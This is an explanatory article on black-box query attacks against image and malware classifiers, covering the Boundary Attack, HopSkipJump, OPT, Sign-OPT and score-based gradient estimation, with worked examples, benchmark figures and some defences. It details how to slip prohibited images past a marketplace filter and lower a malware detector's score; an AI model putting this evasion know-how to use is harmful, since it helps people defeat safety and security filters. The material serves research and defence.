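# Incremental query attacks on image and malware classifiers, and the defences against them

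## What is an incremental attack on a classifier?

An incremental attack on a classifier is a search for an input that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker sends many slightly different inputs and uses the classifier's output for each one to choose the next. The attacker can do this through the same interface that ordinary customers use, without breaking into the system or knowing anything about the model behind it.

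Suppose an online marketplace runs every uploaded photograph through an image classifier and refuses any labelled "pistol". A seller who wants to post a picture of a pistol starts with a photograph of a garden chair, which the site accepts. The seller blends in a little of the pistol photograph, uploads the result, and blends in more if the site accepts it. If the site refuses it, the seller goes back a step and tries a slightly different blend. If this works, the seller ends up with a picture that any person would see as a pistol but the classifier still labels "chair".

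Suppose someone has written a program that steals passwords, and a malware detector gives it a score of 0.97, where 1 means certainly malicious. The attacker edits the program without changing its behaviour, submits the new version and checks the score. The attacker keeps the edit if the score falls, say to 0.93, and undoes it if the score rises. The attacker repeats this until the score drops below the detector's alarm threshold, or until they run out of time or give up.

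### Classifiers, adversarial examples and perturbations

A classifier is a model that puts an input into one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. For the pistol photograph, the scores might be 0.70 for "pistol", 0.20 for "chair" and 0.10 for "lamp", so the label is "pistol".

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although its real content or function is unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a broader definition in its glossary, which covers any modified test input that makes a trained model misclassify or misbehave. The glossary doesn't require the content to stay the same, but the main text adds a similar condition,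 that the altered sample should resemble the original by some measure of distance. Without such a condition, an attacker could completely paint over a pistol in an image and count the new label as a success, even though the classifier would be right.

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original input, x. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) writes it as δ, so the adversarial example is x + δ. For an image, δ lists how much brighter or darker each pixel has become. For example, if an image has three grey pixels with brightness values of 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker changes them to 103, 150 and 196, the perturbation is (3, 0, −4). Its size depends on the norm, the rule that turns this list into a single number.

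- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm in the mathematical sense, but everyone calls it one.)
- The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of 3² + 0² + 4²: 5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel: 4.

Two other perturbations of the same image show how much hangs on the choice.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
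|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 5.2 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The smallest change is in a different row for each norm. An attacker under an L-infinity limit will tend to spread a faint change over the whole picture, while an L0 limit allows drastic changes to a handful of pixels. So a claim that an attack needs only "small" perturbations is ambiguous unless the norm is stated. None of the three norms measures how noticeable a change is to people. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes many brightness values, but hardly anyone would notice. The norms are even less informative for programs, since changing a single byte can stop a program from running.

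*Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers that return scores, defines the attacker's task using an original input x₀, its correct label y, and two limits. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of the change, measured by the chosen norm, and the query budget n caps the number of queries, where a query is one input and the answer it gets. The attacker succeeds by finding, within n queries, an input x that is at most ε from x₀ and that the classifier labels as something other than y. An attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which this works. It means little without both limits, because the same attack can fail on most images at one budget and succeed on nearly all of them at a looser one.

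The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches from one class to another. Scores give a handy way to tell how far off it is. Write f_y(x) for the score that input x gets for class y, and define

margin(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), where k runs over all classes other than y.

The pistol photograph has a margin of 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. At the boundary, two classes tie and the margin is zero. If the attacker's changes bring "pistol" down to 0.45 and "chair" up to 0.47, the margin is −0.02 and the label changes from "pistol" to "chair". *Dashed Line Defense* uses this sign change as its test of success. The margin measures distance in scores rather than pixels, so even an image with a large margin may be only a very small perturbation away from the boundary, which makes adversarial examples possible.

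Attackers also differ in which wrong label they want. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. The marketplace seller, for example, would accept either "lamp" or "chair". In a targeted attack, the attacker needs a particular label, as when an intruder at a face-recognition gate has to pass as somebody on the staff list. Vassilev and colleagues introduce adversarial examples as samples whose class can change to whatever the attacker chooses, which describes the targeted case, but a page later they allow both. The two kinds of attack can use much the same search. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the targeted and untargeted versions of one well-known method, the Boundary Attack, as differing only in the test for what counts as adversarial. The distinction disappears for a malware detector with only two labels, "malicious" and "benign", because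 each file has only one possible wrong label.

### What the attacker can see

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's training data, architecture and settings. This attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how to change all the pixels at once to reduce the margin fastest, rather than learning this by trial. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to test how a system holds up in the worst case.

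A black-box attacker can query the classifier but has little or no other access or knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces that exist for normal use, such as a cloud provider's paid classification service. Grey-box attackers fall between the two extremes. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may know which features the system extracts from an input before classifying it. Knowing the features matters a lot in attacks on security products, which commonly work this way.

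Black-box attacks differ mainly in what the classifier returns for each query. A score-based attack uses the confidence scores, while a decision-based attack, which many papers call a hard-label attack, has only the predicted label. In the malware example, when an edit moves the score from 0.97 to 0.93, an attacker who sees scores learns that the edit helped, but one who sees only labels gets "malicious" both times and learns next to nothing. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) explains that labels flip only near the decision boundary, so the function that the attacker is trying to minimise is discontinuous, flat almost everywhere with a sudden step.

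That is one reason why *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* treats score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against. Decision-based attacks work on more services, because they need only labels. A service might also return partial scores, either by rounding them to whole percentages or by giving them only for the top few classes. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes the attacker as constrained by the query budget and the granularity of the information returned, and the service's operator has some control over both.

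An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. That knowledge is separate from what the interface returns. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box, which fits awkwardly with query attacks, because an attacker may know exactly how a defence works from reading the paper that describes it and still get only scores from the model. The subtitle of *Dashed Line Defense* refers to this combination as "adaptive score-based query attacks". It is the realistic case for a defender to worry about, since defences get published and model parameters often do not.

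### Where incremental attacks belong, and what people call them

NIST's scheme separates attacks by the stage at which they act. Poisoning attacks interfere with training, for instance by adding altered samples to the training data. Evasion attacks change the input and leave the trained model as it is, a method that goes back at least to spammers getting past early filters. Incremental attacks are evasion attacks, and in the NIST index they fall under "black-box evasion". The index classes this as an integrity violation, meaning an attack that forces a system to produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker.

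People also use query access to copy a model or to extract information about its training data, so a strange run of queries does not prove an evasion attempt. Much evasion also involves no incremental search. In a NIST document, Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and co-workers of a commercial detector for phishing webpages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. The malware cases in the same document, including one against a detector made by the security company Cylance, were demonstrations by researchers, not attacks in the wild. One product and a handful of demonstrations are thin evidence of how often criminals run incremental searches, and a patient attacker who succeeded would leave an operator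 with few obvious signs.

Transfer attacks are the other main option for an attacker without inside knowledge. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and then tries it on the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) points out that this requires no interaction with the target while building the example. An incremental attack uses the target's responses to build the example, and according to *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, this makes it succeed more often than transfer attacks, which have inconsistent success.

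"Incremental attack" is not a standard term. NIST's glossary has no entry for it, and research papers refer instead to query-based, score-based, decision-based and iterative attacks, which they group in different ways. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) lists three types of black-box attack: transfer, score-based and decision-based. *OTI* (2026), which proposes a measure of how easy an image is to attack, groups attacks by the source of the perturbation, as gradient-based, query-based or generation-based. Generation-based attacks use a neural network to produce the altered input.

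None of the usual terms means quite the same thing as "incremental". "Iterative" is too broad because many white-box attacks also proceed in steps. For example, projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, recalculates the gradient at every step without querying a remote service. "Query-based" is the closest term. Taken literally, it would include submitting a fixed list of unrelated files and keeping whichever get through, but in practice researchers use it for searches in which earlier answers guide later queries.

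The term also has at least one quite different use. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) uses "Incremental Attack" for a method of corrupting a model that keeps learning from a stream of data. The attacker knows the whole stream, the training algorithm and any defences. In each round the attacker finds the training point that would do the most damage if it changed, changes it slightly, and repeats until the permitted number of points have changed or the procedure converges. The method is greedy and works in steps, as incremental evasion attacks often do, but it alters training data and sends no queries. A literature search for the phrase can therefore easily return work on data poisoning.

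NIST is revising the official vocabulary. It released a draft successor to the 2025 document on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The abstract of the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), keeps the earlier edition's framework of attack stages and attacker goals, capabilities and knowledge. The visible change in wording is from "AI systems" to "SI systems", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". The sentences around the new term are otherwise the same, so nothing suggests that the document covers a different class of machine.

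The change in emphasis is larger. NIST (2026) describes the draft in its announcement as focused on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions on a user's behalf, and points to a new index for such attacks. The 2025 edition covered agent security in less than a page. NIST's main focus has thus moved away from attacks on plain classifiers, for which the March 2025 text remains the finished edition to cite.

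### Two directions of search

The marketplace seller and the malware author search in opposite directions. The seller starts with the picture of the garden chair, which gets the desired label on the first query but is a very large perturbation of the pistol photograph. The seller then tries to shrink the perturbation. The malware author starts with the original password stealer, which the detector catches, and adds small changes until the detector no longer catches it.

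A search that shrinks a large change can start from almost any input that the classifier already mislabels in the way the attacker wants. An untargeted attack can start from random noise or a photograph of some other object, while the natural starting point for a targeted attack is an image of the target class. The attacker then moves the input towards the original, checking at each step that the label has not switched back. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the classic example, the Boundary Attack.

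A search that begins at the original usually needs scores. The attacker repeatedly tries a small change, keeps it only if the margin falls, and stops once the margin drops below zero or the query budget runs out. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* calls this hill-climbing and lists it as a common rule in query attacks. A variant uses a batch of queries to estimate the gradient, then steps in the direction of the estimate.

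Interrupting an attack leaves the attacker with a different result depending on the direction of the search, which affects how to interpret a test of a defence. In a shrinking search, the attacker already has an input that the classifier gets wrong, but the change may be too large to pass unnoticed. In a search from the original, the change is within the size limit but does not work yet. A defence that only slows the attacker down can therefore leave a shrinking search with a blotchy but usable picture. Whether that counts as a successful defence depends on who will look at the picture. Buyers on a marketplace would notice the blotches, but there is nobody to notice them if no person ever checks the filter.

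An attacker's access does not fully determine the direction of the attack. An attacker who sees scores can also start with a large change and shrink it, and *Tuning for Two Adversaries* describes most query-based attacks as first locating the decision boundary by binary search. That seems too broad, since the same paper singles out a leading score-based method that tries square-shaped changes at random, and such a method can start at the original without finding the boundary first. The description fits attackers who see only labels much better. Every small variation close to the pistol photograph comes back as "pistol", and a thousand such answers may give no hint of which direction to move in. Near the boundary, a single label tells the attacker which side an input is on, so the attacker starts with an input on the far side and works back towards the original.

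## How can an attacker shrink a change when only the label is visible?

An attacker who sees only labels begins with an input that already gets the wanted label and looks for others that are closer to the original. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write the task as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x′, x∗) subject to φ(x′) = 1

Here x∗ is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and d is the distance between them, usually the L2 or L-infinity norm of the perturbation. The function φ equals 1 when the classifier returns a label that the attacker wants and −1 when it doesn't. Researchers call x′ adversarial whenever φ(x′) = 1, even if it is still an ordinary photograph of a chair that the classifier correctly labels "chair". The attacker has both inputs, so can calculate d without querying the classifier, but needs one query for each value of φ.

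Suppose an image has only two pixel values, x1 and x2, with no limits on brightness. The original is (0, 0), and the classifier mislabels every point where x1 + 2·x2 is at least 5, so the decision boundary is a straight line. The attacker starts at (10, 0), which is mislabelled but far from the original. The closest mislabelled point is (1, 2), at a distance of √5, or about 2.24, where a line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The attacker doesn't know where the boundary or this point is, and can only choose points and look at their labels.

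Moving straight towards the original works only as far as (5, 0). The points (7, 0) and (5, 0) are adversarial, but (4.9, 0) is not. At (5, 0) the distance is 5, more than twice the minimum. To get closer, the attacker has to move along the boundary, but cannot tell from a label which way to go.

### The Boundary Attack

Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge, who introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this by trying random directions and keeping the ones that work. The search goes like this:

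1. The attacker picks a starting image that is already adversarial: random noise, redrawn if the classifier happens to return the correct label, or an image of the target class if the attack is targeted.
2. The attacker takes a random sideways step. Its length is a small fraction δ of the current distance to the original, and the attacker adjusts it so that the new image is exactly as far from the original as the old one. A query shows whether the new image is still adversarial.
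3. If it is, the attacker moves it slightly towards the original, by a fraction ε of the distance, and queries again.
4. If the label reverts, the attacker discards the new image and goes back to the last one that worked.
5. The attacker adjusts δ and ε according to how often recent steps have succeeded, and repeats from step 2.

In the example, sideways steps from (5, 0) follow a circle of radius 5 around the original. A step upwards leads to about (4.9, 1), where x1 + 2·x2 is 6.9, so the attacker now has room to move closer to the original. A step downwards leads to about (4.9, −1), where the sum is 2.9 and the label reverts, so the attacker stays at (5, 0).

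The attacker adjusts δ using the same picture of the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of all sideways steps should end on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the boundary must curve noticeably over that length, and the attacker shortens the step. If half or more do, the attacker lengthens it. The attacker tunes ε in a similar way, using the success rate of the inward steps. Close to the original, only very small inward steps succeed, and the search has converged when ε is almost zero.

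The attacker needs only a yes-or-no test and one input that passes it. The procedure doesn't depend on how the classifier works, and the output doesn't even have to be a class. An attacker could use the same search to find an image whose correct label has dropped out of the classifier's top five, or a sound recording that a speech recogniser transcribes badly enough to pass the test.

### How well the random search works

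*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* compares the method with three gradient-based white-box attacks. The researchers used 1,000 images each from MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 250 from ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They ran the ImageNet tests on three networks. They measured the median squared L2 distance per pixel value, so smaller numbers mean a more effective attack.

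| Untargeted attack | MNIST (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (×10⁻⁶) | ImageNet, VGG-19 (×10⁻⁷) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 (×10⁻⁷) | ImageNet, Inception-v3 (×10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

In untargeted attacks, the Boundary Attack found smaller changes than the Carlini & Wagner attack, one of the strongest white-box methods, in every test except MNIST. DeepFool, another white-box method, found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack on all three ImageNet networks. The Boundary Attack still did very well for a method that used only labels, since the other two could see the whole model. It did worse in targeted attacks, where its changes were larger than Carlini & Wagner's by about 16% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10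 and 32% on VGG-19, measured as distance rather than squared distance.

Random search also risks getting stuck at a perturbation that is larger than necessary. The researchers checked this by running the attack ten times on one image. The runs ended at two clearly different perturbations, but these were about equally small.

Averaged over 20 images, the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million predictions from ResNet-50 to converge. Attacks that use gradients needed far fewer. DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations, and the Carlini & Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needs more queries because each label tells it only whether one particular image is adversarial, whereas a single gradient gives information about every pixel.

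However, most of those 1.2 million queries went on refining changes that people could hardly see. One targeted attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see a cat with no trace of the dog, but the network still returned "Dalmatian". The distances in 12 untargeted searches also fell steeply at the start, and the change became almost imperceptible after very few steps. A defender who assumes that an attack needs 1.2 million queries will therefore badly overestimate the number, because an attacker who only needs to keep people from noticing the change can stop much sooner.

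### Distillation and a commercial service

The same paper tests the Boundary Attack against defensive distillation. In this defence, the defender trains a network with a "temperature" setting that softens its scores, then trains a second network to reproduce those softened scores. The defender lowers the temperature again when the second network goes into use. This pushes its scores to almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradients that white-box attackers rely on almost disappear. In early tests, the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The rate returned to almost 100% when attackers calculated gradients from the network's raw outputs, before their conversion into probabilities.

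An attacker who uses only labels never has this problem. On the distilled networks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method failed completely, while the Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples. Compared with the undefended networks, the median squared distance rose from 3.6 to 4.2 thousandths on MNIST and from 5.6 to 13 millionths on CIFAR-10. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* describes the image changes needed with and without distillation as fairly similar in size. That is fair for MNIST, where the unsquared distance grew by 8%, but a little generous for CIFAR-10, where it grew by about half. Distillation may have pushed the boundary back somewhat, but much less than one would have inferred from the 0.5% success rate.

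The researchers also attacked two models run by the company Clarifai, one that recognises more than 500 brands and another that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. They chose several photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them and reduced them to 100 by 100 pixels. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. They counted an attack as successful if Clarifai returned a different name or none at all.

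These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For a few logos, such as those of Shell and SAP, the attack reached squared distances of around 10⁻⁷, as it had on ImageNet. Most of the others ended between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², roughly 100 to 300 times further in ordinary (unsquared) distance, and some of these pictures had slightly noticeable noise. The paper shows five altered pictures for each model and gives no success rate, so the trials prove that the attack can work on a commercial service but are little evidence of how often it would.

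### HopSkipJump

When a step fails in the Boundary Attack, the attacker has used a query and goes back to the previous point. Chen and colleagues consider this wasteful, because if a step in one direction makes the label revert, a step in the opposite direction would probably have worked. Their method, HopSkipJump, uses both successful and failed steps to estimate which way the boundary faces.

A round begins with a binary search. The attacker draws a straight line from the current adversarial image to the original and queries the midpoint. If the midpoint is adversarial, the boundary lies in the half nearer the original; otherwise it lies in the other half. Each further query halves the remaining segment. At the precision that Chen and colleagues recommend for L2 distance, a search on a 224-by-224 colour image takes 26 queries. The search always stops on the adversarial side of the boundary,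 at a point x_t, where t is the round number.

Next, the attacker estimates the boundary's normal, the direction that points at a right angle away from the boundary and into the adversarial region. The attacker sends B probes, each a copy of x_t with a tiny random change, and combines the answers:

estimated normal = (1/B) × Σ φ(x_t + δ·u_b)·u_b, summed over b = 1, …, B

Each u_b is a random direction of length 1, and δ is now the size of the probe. The sum includes an adversarial probe's direction unchanged and reverses the direction of any other probe, for which φ is −1, so every term points roughly towards the adversarial side. The parts of the terms along the normal add up, while the sideways parts are random and tend to cancel. The full method also subtracts the average φ from each φ, which reduces the noise when x_t is slightly off the boundary and most probes get the same answer. The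 first round uses 100 probes, and the number grows with the square root of t.

The probes have to be extremely small. The recommended δ is the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. In a large picture, this changes a typical pixel by thousands of times less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Such probes work in a laboratory, where the classifier accepts decimal pixel values. In ordinary image files, rounding would erase these changes, so an attacker uploading such files would have to use larger, less accurate probes.

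Finally, the attacker takes a step along the estimated normal. The step length starts at the current distance divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the new point is adversarial. A new binary search towards the original begins the next round. For L-infinity distance, the attacker uses only the sign of each component of the estimate, so every pixel moves by the same amount. The binary search then adjusts a limit on how far each pixel may differ from the original, instead of following a straight line back to it.

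### A worked example in two dimensions

With the original at (0, 0) and the start at (10, 0), the first binary search ends at (5, 0). Suppose for now that the attacker knows the exact normal, (1, 2) scaled to length 1, or about (0.45, 0.89). The search then runs as follows.

| Round t | Point on the boundary | Distance | Step length | Point after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | (7.24, 4.47) |
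| 2 | (2.24, 1.38) | 2.63 | 1.86 | (3.07, 3.04) |
| 3 | (1.67, 1.66) | 2.36 | 1.36 | (2.28, 2.88) |
| 4 | (1.42, 1.79) | 2.28 | | |

The first step takes the attacker farther from the original, from a distance of 5 to 8.5. But the straight line from the new point, (7.24, 4.47), back to the original crosses the boundary at a distance of only 2.63. The next two rounds reduce the distance to 2.36 and then 2.28, close to the minimum of 2.24.

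A real attacker has to estimate the normal, which is easy in two dimensions. Suppose four probes from (5, 0) point right, up, left and down. The first two are adversarial and the last two are not. Reversing the last two and adding all four gives (2, 2), which is about 18 degrees from the true normal. After the binary search, a first step in that direction leads to a distance of 2.96, compared with 2.63 for the true normal, so four labels are enough to get most of the benefit.

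### What the convergence theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that the search converges in a simpler setting than the attacker's. The theorem covers a classifier with two classes and assumes that the attacker knows the exact gradient of the score margin, which is perpendicular to the boundary at points on it. The margin must be twice differentiable, with a gradient that does not change too abruptly and is bounded away from zero on the boundary. At iteration t, the step length must be the current distance multiplied by t to the power −q, for some q strictly between 1/2 and 1.

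Under these conditions, the line from the original to x_t gradually lines up with the normal. By the theorem, the cosine of the angle between them approaches 1, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant times t to the power q − 1. In the worked example, the cosine goes from 0.45 to 0.85 to 0.95 in the first three rows. When it reaches 1, no small move along the boundary brings the attacker any closer to the original, to first order. That point is the closest one if the boundary is straight, but a curved boundary may have a much closer point elsewhere.

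HopSkipJump doesn't fully meet the theorem's conditions, because it uses an estimate of the normal and its step length corresponds to q = 1/2, just outside the permitted range. A second theorem partly justifies the estimate by showing that it points in the right direction on average as δ shrinks to zero. The step length is based on both theory and a test on CIFAR-10, in which it did better than constant steps, steps that shrank faster and steps proportional to the distance.

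### Distances after a fixed number of queries

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on 1,000 images from each of the smaller data sets and 100 from ImageNet. The table gives the median L2 distance for ResNet networks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data set and goal | Boundary Attack: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | HopSkipJump: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
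|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

In every row, HopSkipJump reached a smaller distance with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. A distance of 0.84 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture changes each pixel value by about half a brightness level, and a distance of 10.95 changes it by about seven levels.

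Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained much harder, partly because a particular wrong label is harder to get than any wrong label. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the search, which starts from an arbitrary image of the target class, may get trapped in a bad local minimum. On ImageNet, the targeted attack had not converged at 25,000 queries, the most they allowed. They judged by eye that untargeted attacks there produced good adversarial examples with about 1,000 queries, while targeted ones needed 10,000 to 20,000.

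They also tried HopSkipJump on defended MNIST models, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on the change. Against defensive distillation, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. Against a model trained on adversarial examples, it succeeded on only 11% with 50,000 queries, and a white-box attack succeeded on only 7.4%. Distillation mostly hides the model's gradient, so it does little to stop HopSkipJump, which never uses that gradient. Training on adversarial examples moves the boundary further from the images, so HopSkipJump needs larger changes to cross it.

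HopSkipJump works even when the classifier has no gradient. Chen and colleagues built a classifier that turns every pixel black or white and passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees, so its output changes only in jumps. With the black-and-white threshold at half brightness, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. With a much lower threshold, about 96% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within a distance of 3 after only 1,000 queries.

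### Why an image costs so much more than the example

A 224-by-224 picture with three colour channels has 150,528 pixel values, so the normal to the boundary has as many components. Each probe returns only a yes or a no. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *QEBA* that an estimate from 100 probes has an expected cosine of only about 0.02 with the true normal, where 1 is a perfect estimate and 0 a useless one. A cosine of 0.02 means the estimate is nearly 89 degrees off.

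Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give an exact formula for the case where all the probes are at right angles to each other. With q probes in d dimensions,

average squared cosine = (1/d) × (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

Two probes in two dimensions give a squared cosine of 0.82, or a cosine of about 0.9. A hundred probes in 150,528 dimensions give a squared cosine of 0.0004, or a cosine of about 0.02. The attacker would need about 59,000 probes in that many dimensions for a single estimate with a cosine of 0.5, which is still 60 degrees off.

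Suppose the worked example has the same flat boundary and distances, but in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The attacker is at a distance of 5, and their estimate of the normal has a cosine of 0.02 with the true one, so almost all of it is random error. If the attacker takes the prescribed first step of length 5, the binary search ends at a distance of 6.8, which is worse than before. A much shorter step avoids this, but even the best length, about 0.18, shortens the distance by only 0.003, compared with 2.37 for the exact normal.

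The same poor estimate achieves more at the start of a real search, when the attacker is far from the original. If the starting point is 40 times as far from the original as the nearest point of the boundary is, a full-length step cuts the distance by about a fifth, again assuming a flat boundary. The original is so close to the boundary, relative to the attacker's distance, that even a slight movement in the right direction shifts the crossing point a long way. This advantage fades as the attacker gets closer. Real boundaries curve, so the exact figures don't carry over, but the calculation fits the Boundary Attack's progress, in which the distance falls steeply at first and then slowly. It also helps explain why HopSkipJump uses more probes in later rounds.

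This kind of attack uses most of its queries to estimate the normal to the decision boundary, so later researchers tried to do that with fewer queries. Li and colleagues use smooth changes that affect neighbouring pixels together instead of independent noise on every pixel, which leaves far fewer dimensions to explore.

### Searching for a direction instead of a point

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, had already restated the problem as a search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. Their method is called OPT. For any direction θ from the original, let g(θ) be the distance at which the label first becomes wrong. In the two-dimensional example, g is 5 in the direction (1, 0), 2.36 in the direction (1, 1) and 2.24 in the direction (1, 2). The label flips abruptly, but g usually changes gradually as the direction turns, so an attacker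 can measure it for slightly different directions and turn towards smaller values. This works on decision trees too. However, each measurement of g needs a binary search, which takes tens of queries. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, avoid most of these searches by testing only whether a new direction is better than the current one. The attacker goes the current distance in the new direction and sends one query. The boundary is nearer in that direction if the result is adversarial and further away if it isn't. Sign-OPT combines 200 such results to choose each change of direction. On 100 ImageNet pictures, it reached an average L2 distance of 2.99 with 30,000 queries, compared with 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. It performed about as well as HopSkipJump on the smaller data sets and sometimes ended slightly closer to the original.

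The 17.40 for the Boundary Attack is hard to reconcile with the 2.71 that Chen and colleagues report for 20,000 queries on the same type of network. One figure is an average and the other a median, and a few searches that get stuck can raise an average greatly. The two teams also used different images. Distances from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking attacks, even when the query counts are similar.

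Newer methods use fewer queries but mostly follow the same plan. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the typical query-based attack as working in two stages, with refinement starting from a point on the boundary. This reliance on the boundary is also a weakness. Chen and colleagues suggest that a service could limit queries near the boundary, or return "unknown" whenever the classifier has low confidence, which would replace the sharp line between classes with a wide band. They did not test either idea. An "unknown" answer would also help only if the service treats it as suspicious. If the marketplace accepts every picture that the classifier doesn't label "pistol", it would accept the seller's picture whether the answer was "unknown" or "chair".

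## How much do confidence scores help the attacker, and does altering them protect the model?

Confidence scores let an attacker measure progress with nearly every query, because a change that leaves the label at "pistol" can still lower the margin. The search can therefore start at the original image, far from the decision boundary.

### Measuring the slope one pixel at a time

The most thorough way to use scores is to measure how the margin responds to every pixel value separately. Write g(x) for the margin and e_i for a change of 1 in pixel value i alone. If the attacker raises that value by a small amount δ, and then lowers it by the same amount, the two margins are roughly

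g(x + δe_i) ≈ g(x) + δ·s_i + ½δ²·c_i

g(x − δe_i) ≈ g(x) − δ·s_i + ½δ²·c_i

Here s_i is the slope, which the attacker wants to know, and c_i is the curvature. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels both g(x) and the curvature, which leaves

s_i ≈ [g(x + δe_i) − g(x − δe_i)] / 2δ

This is the two-point finite-difference estimate. The attacker could save almost half the queries by comparing each raised value with g(x) instead, but the estimate would then include error from the curvature.

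In the earlier example of an image with two pixel values, the boundary is the line x1 + 2·x2 = 5. If the margin is 0.5 − 0.1·x1 − 0.2·x2, then raising and then lowering the first value by δ = 1 from the original, (0, 0), gives margins of 0.4 and 0.6, a slope of −0.1. Doing the same to the second value gives 0.3 and 0.7, a slope of −0.2. The margin falls fastest in the direction (1, 2), which leads straight to the nearest mislabelled point. All four probes have the correct label, so an attacker without scores would have learned nothing from them.

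The estimate takes exactly two queries per pixel value, as Bhagoji, He and colleagues note in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. That is 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406, according to Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. A real margin also curves, so the attacker needs a new estimate after every step.

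Services often return probabilities rather than logits, the raw scores from which a network calculates them. This hides very little, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out. Recovering that difference matters most when the classifier is almost certain. With two classes, a fall in the top probability from 0.9999 to 0.9998 looks negligible, but the difference between the logits drops from 9.2 to 8.5.

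Attackers can cut the number of queries by changing pixels in random groups, which gives one average slope per group. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks that took a single large step succeeded close to 90% of the time with 200 to 800 queries per image. Attacks with many small steps used around 8,000 queries and succeeded almost every time.

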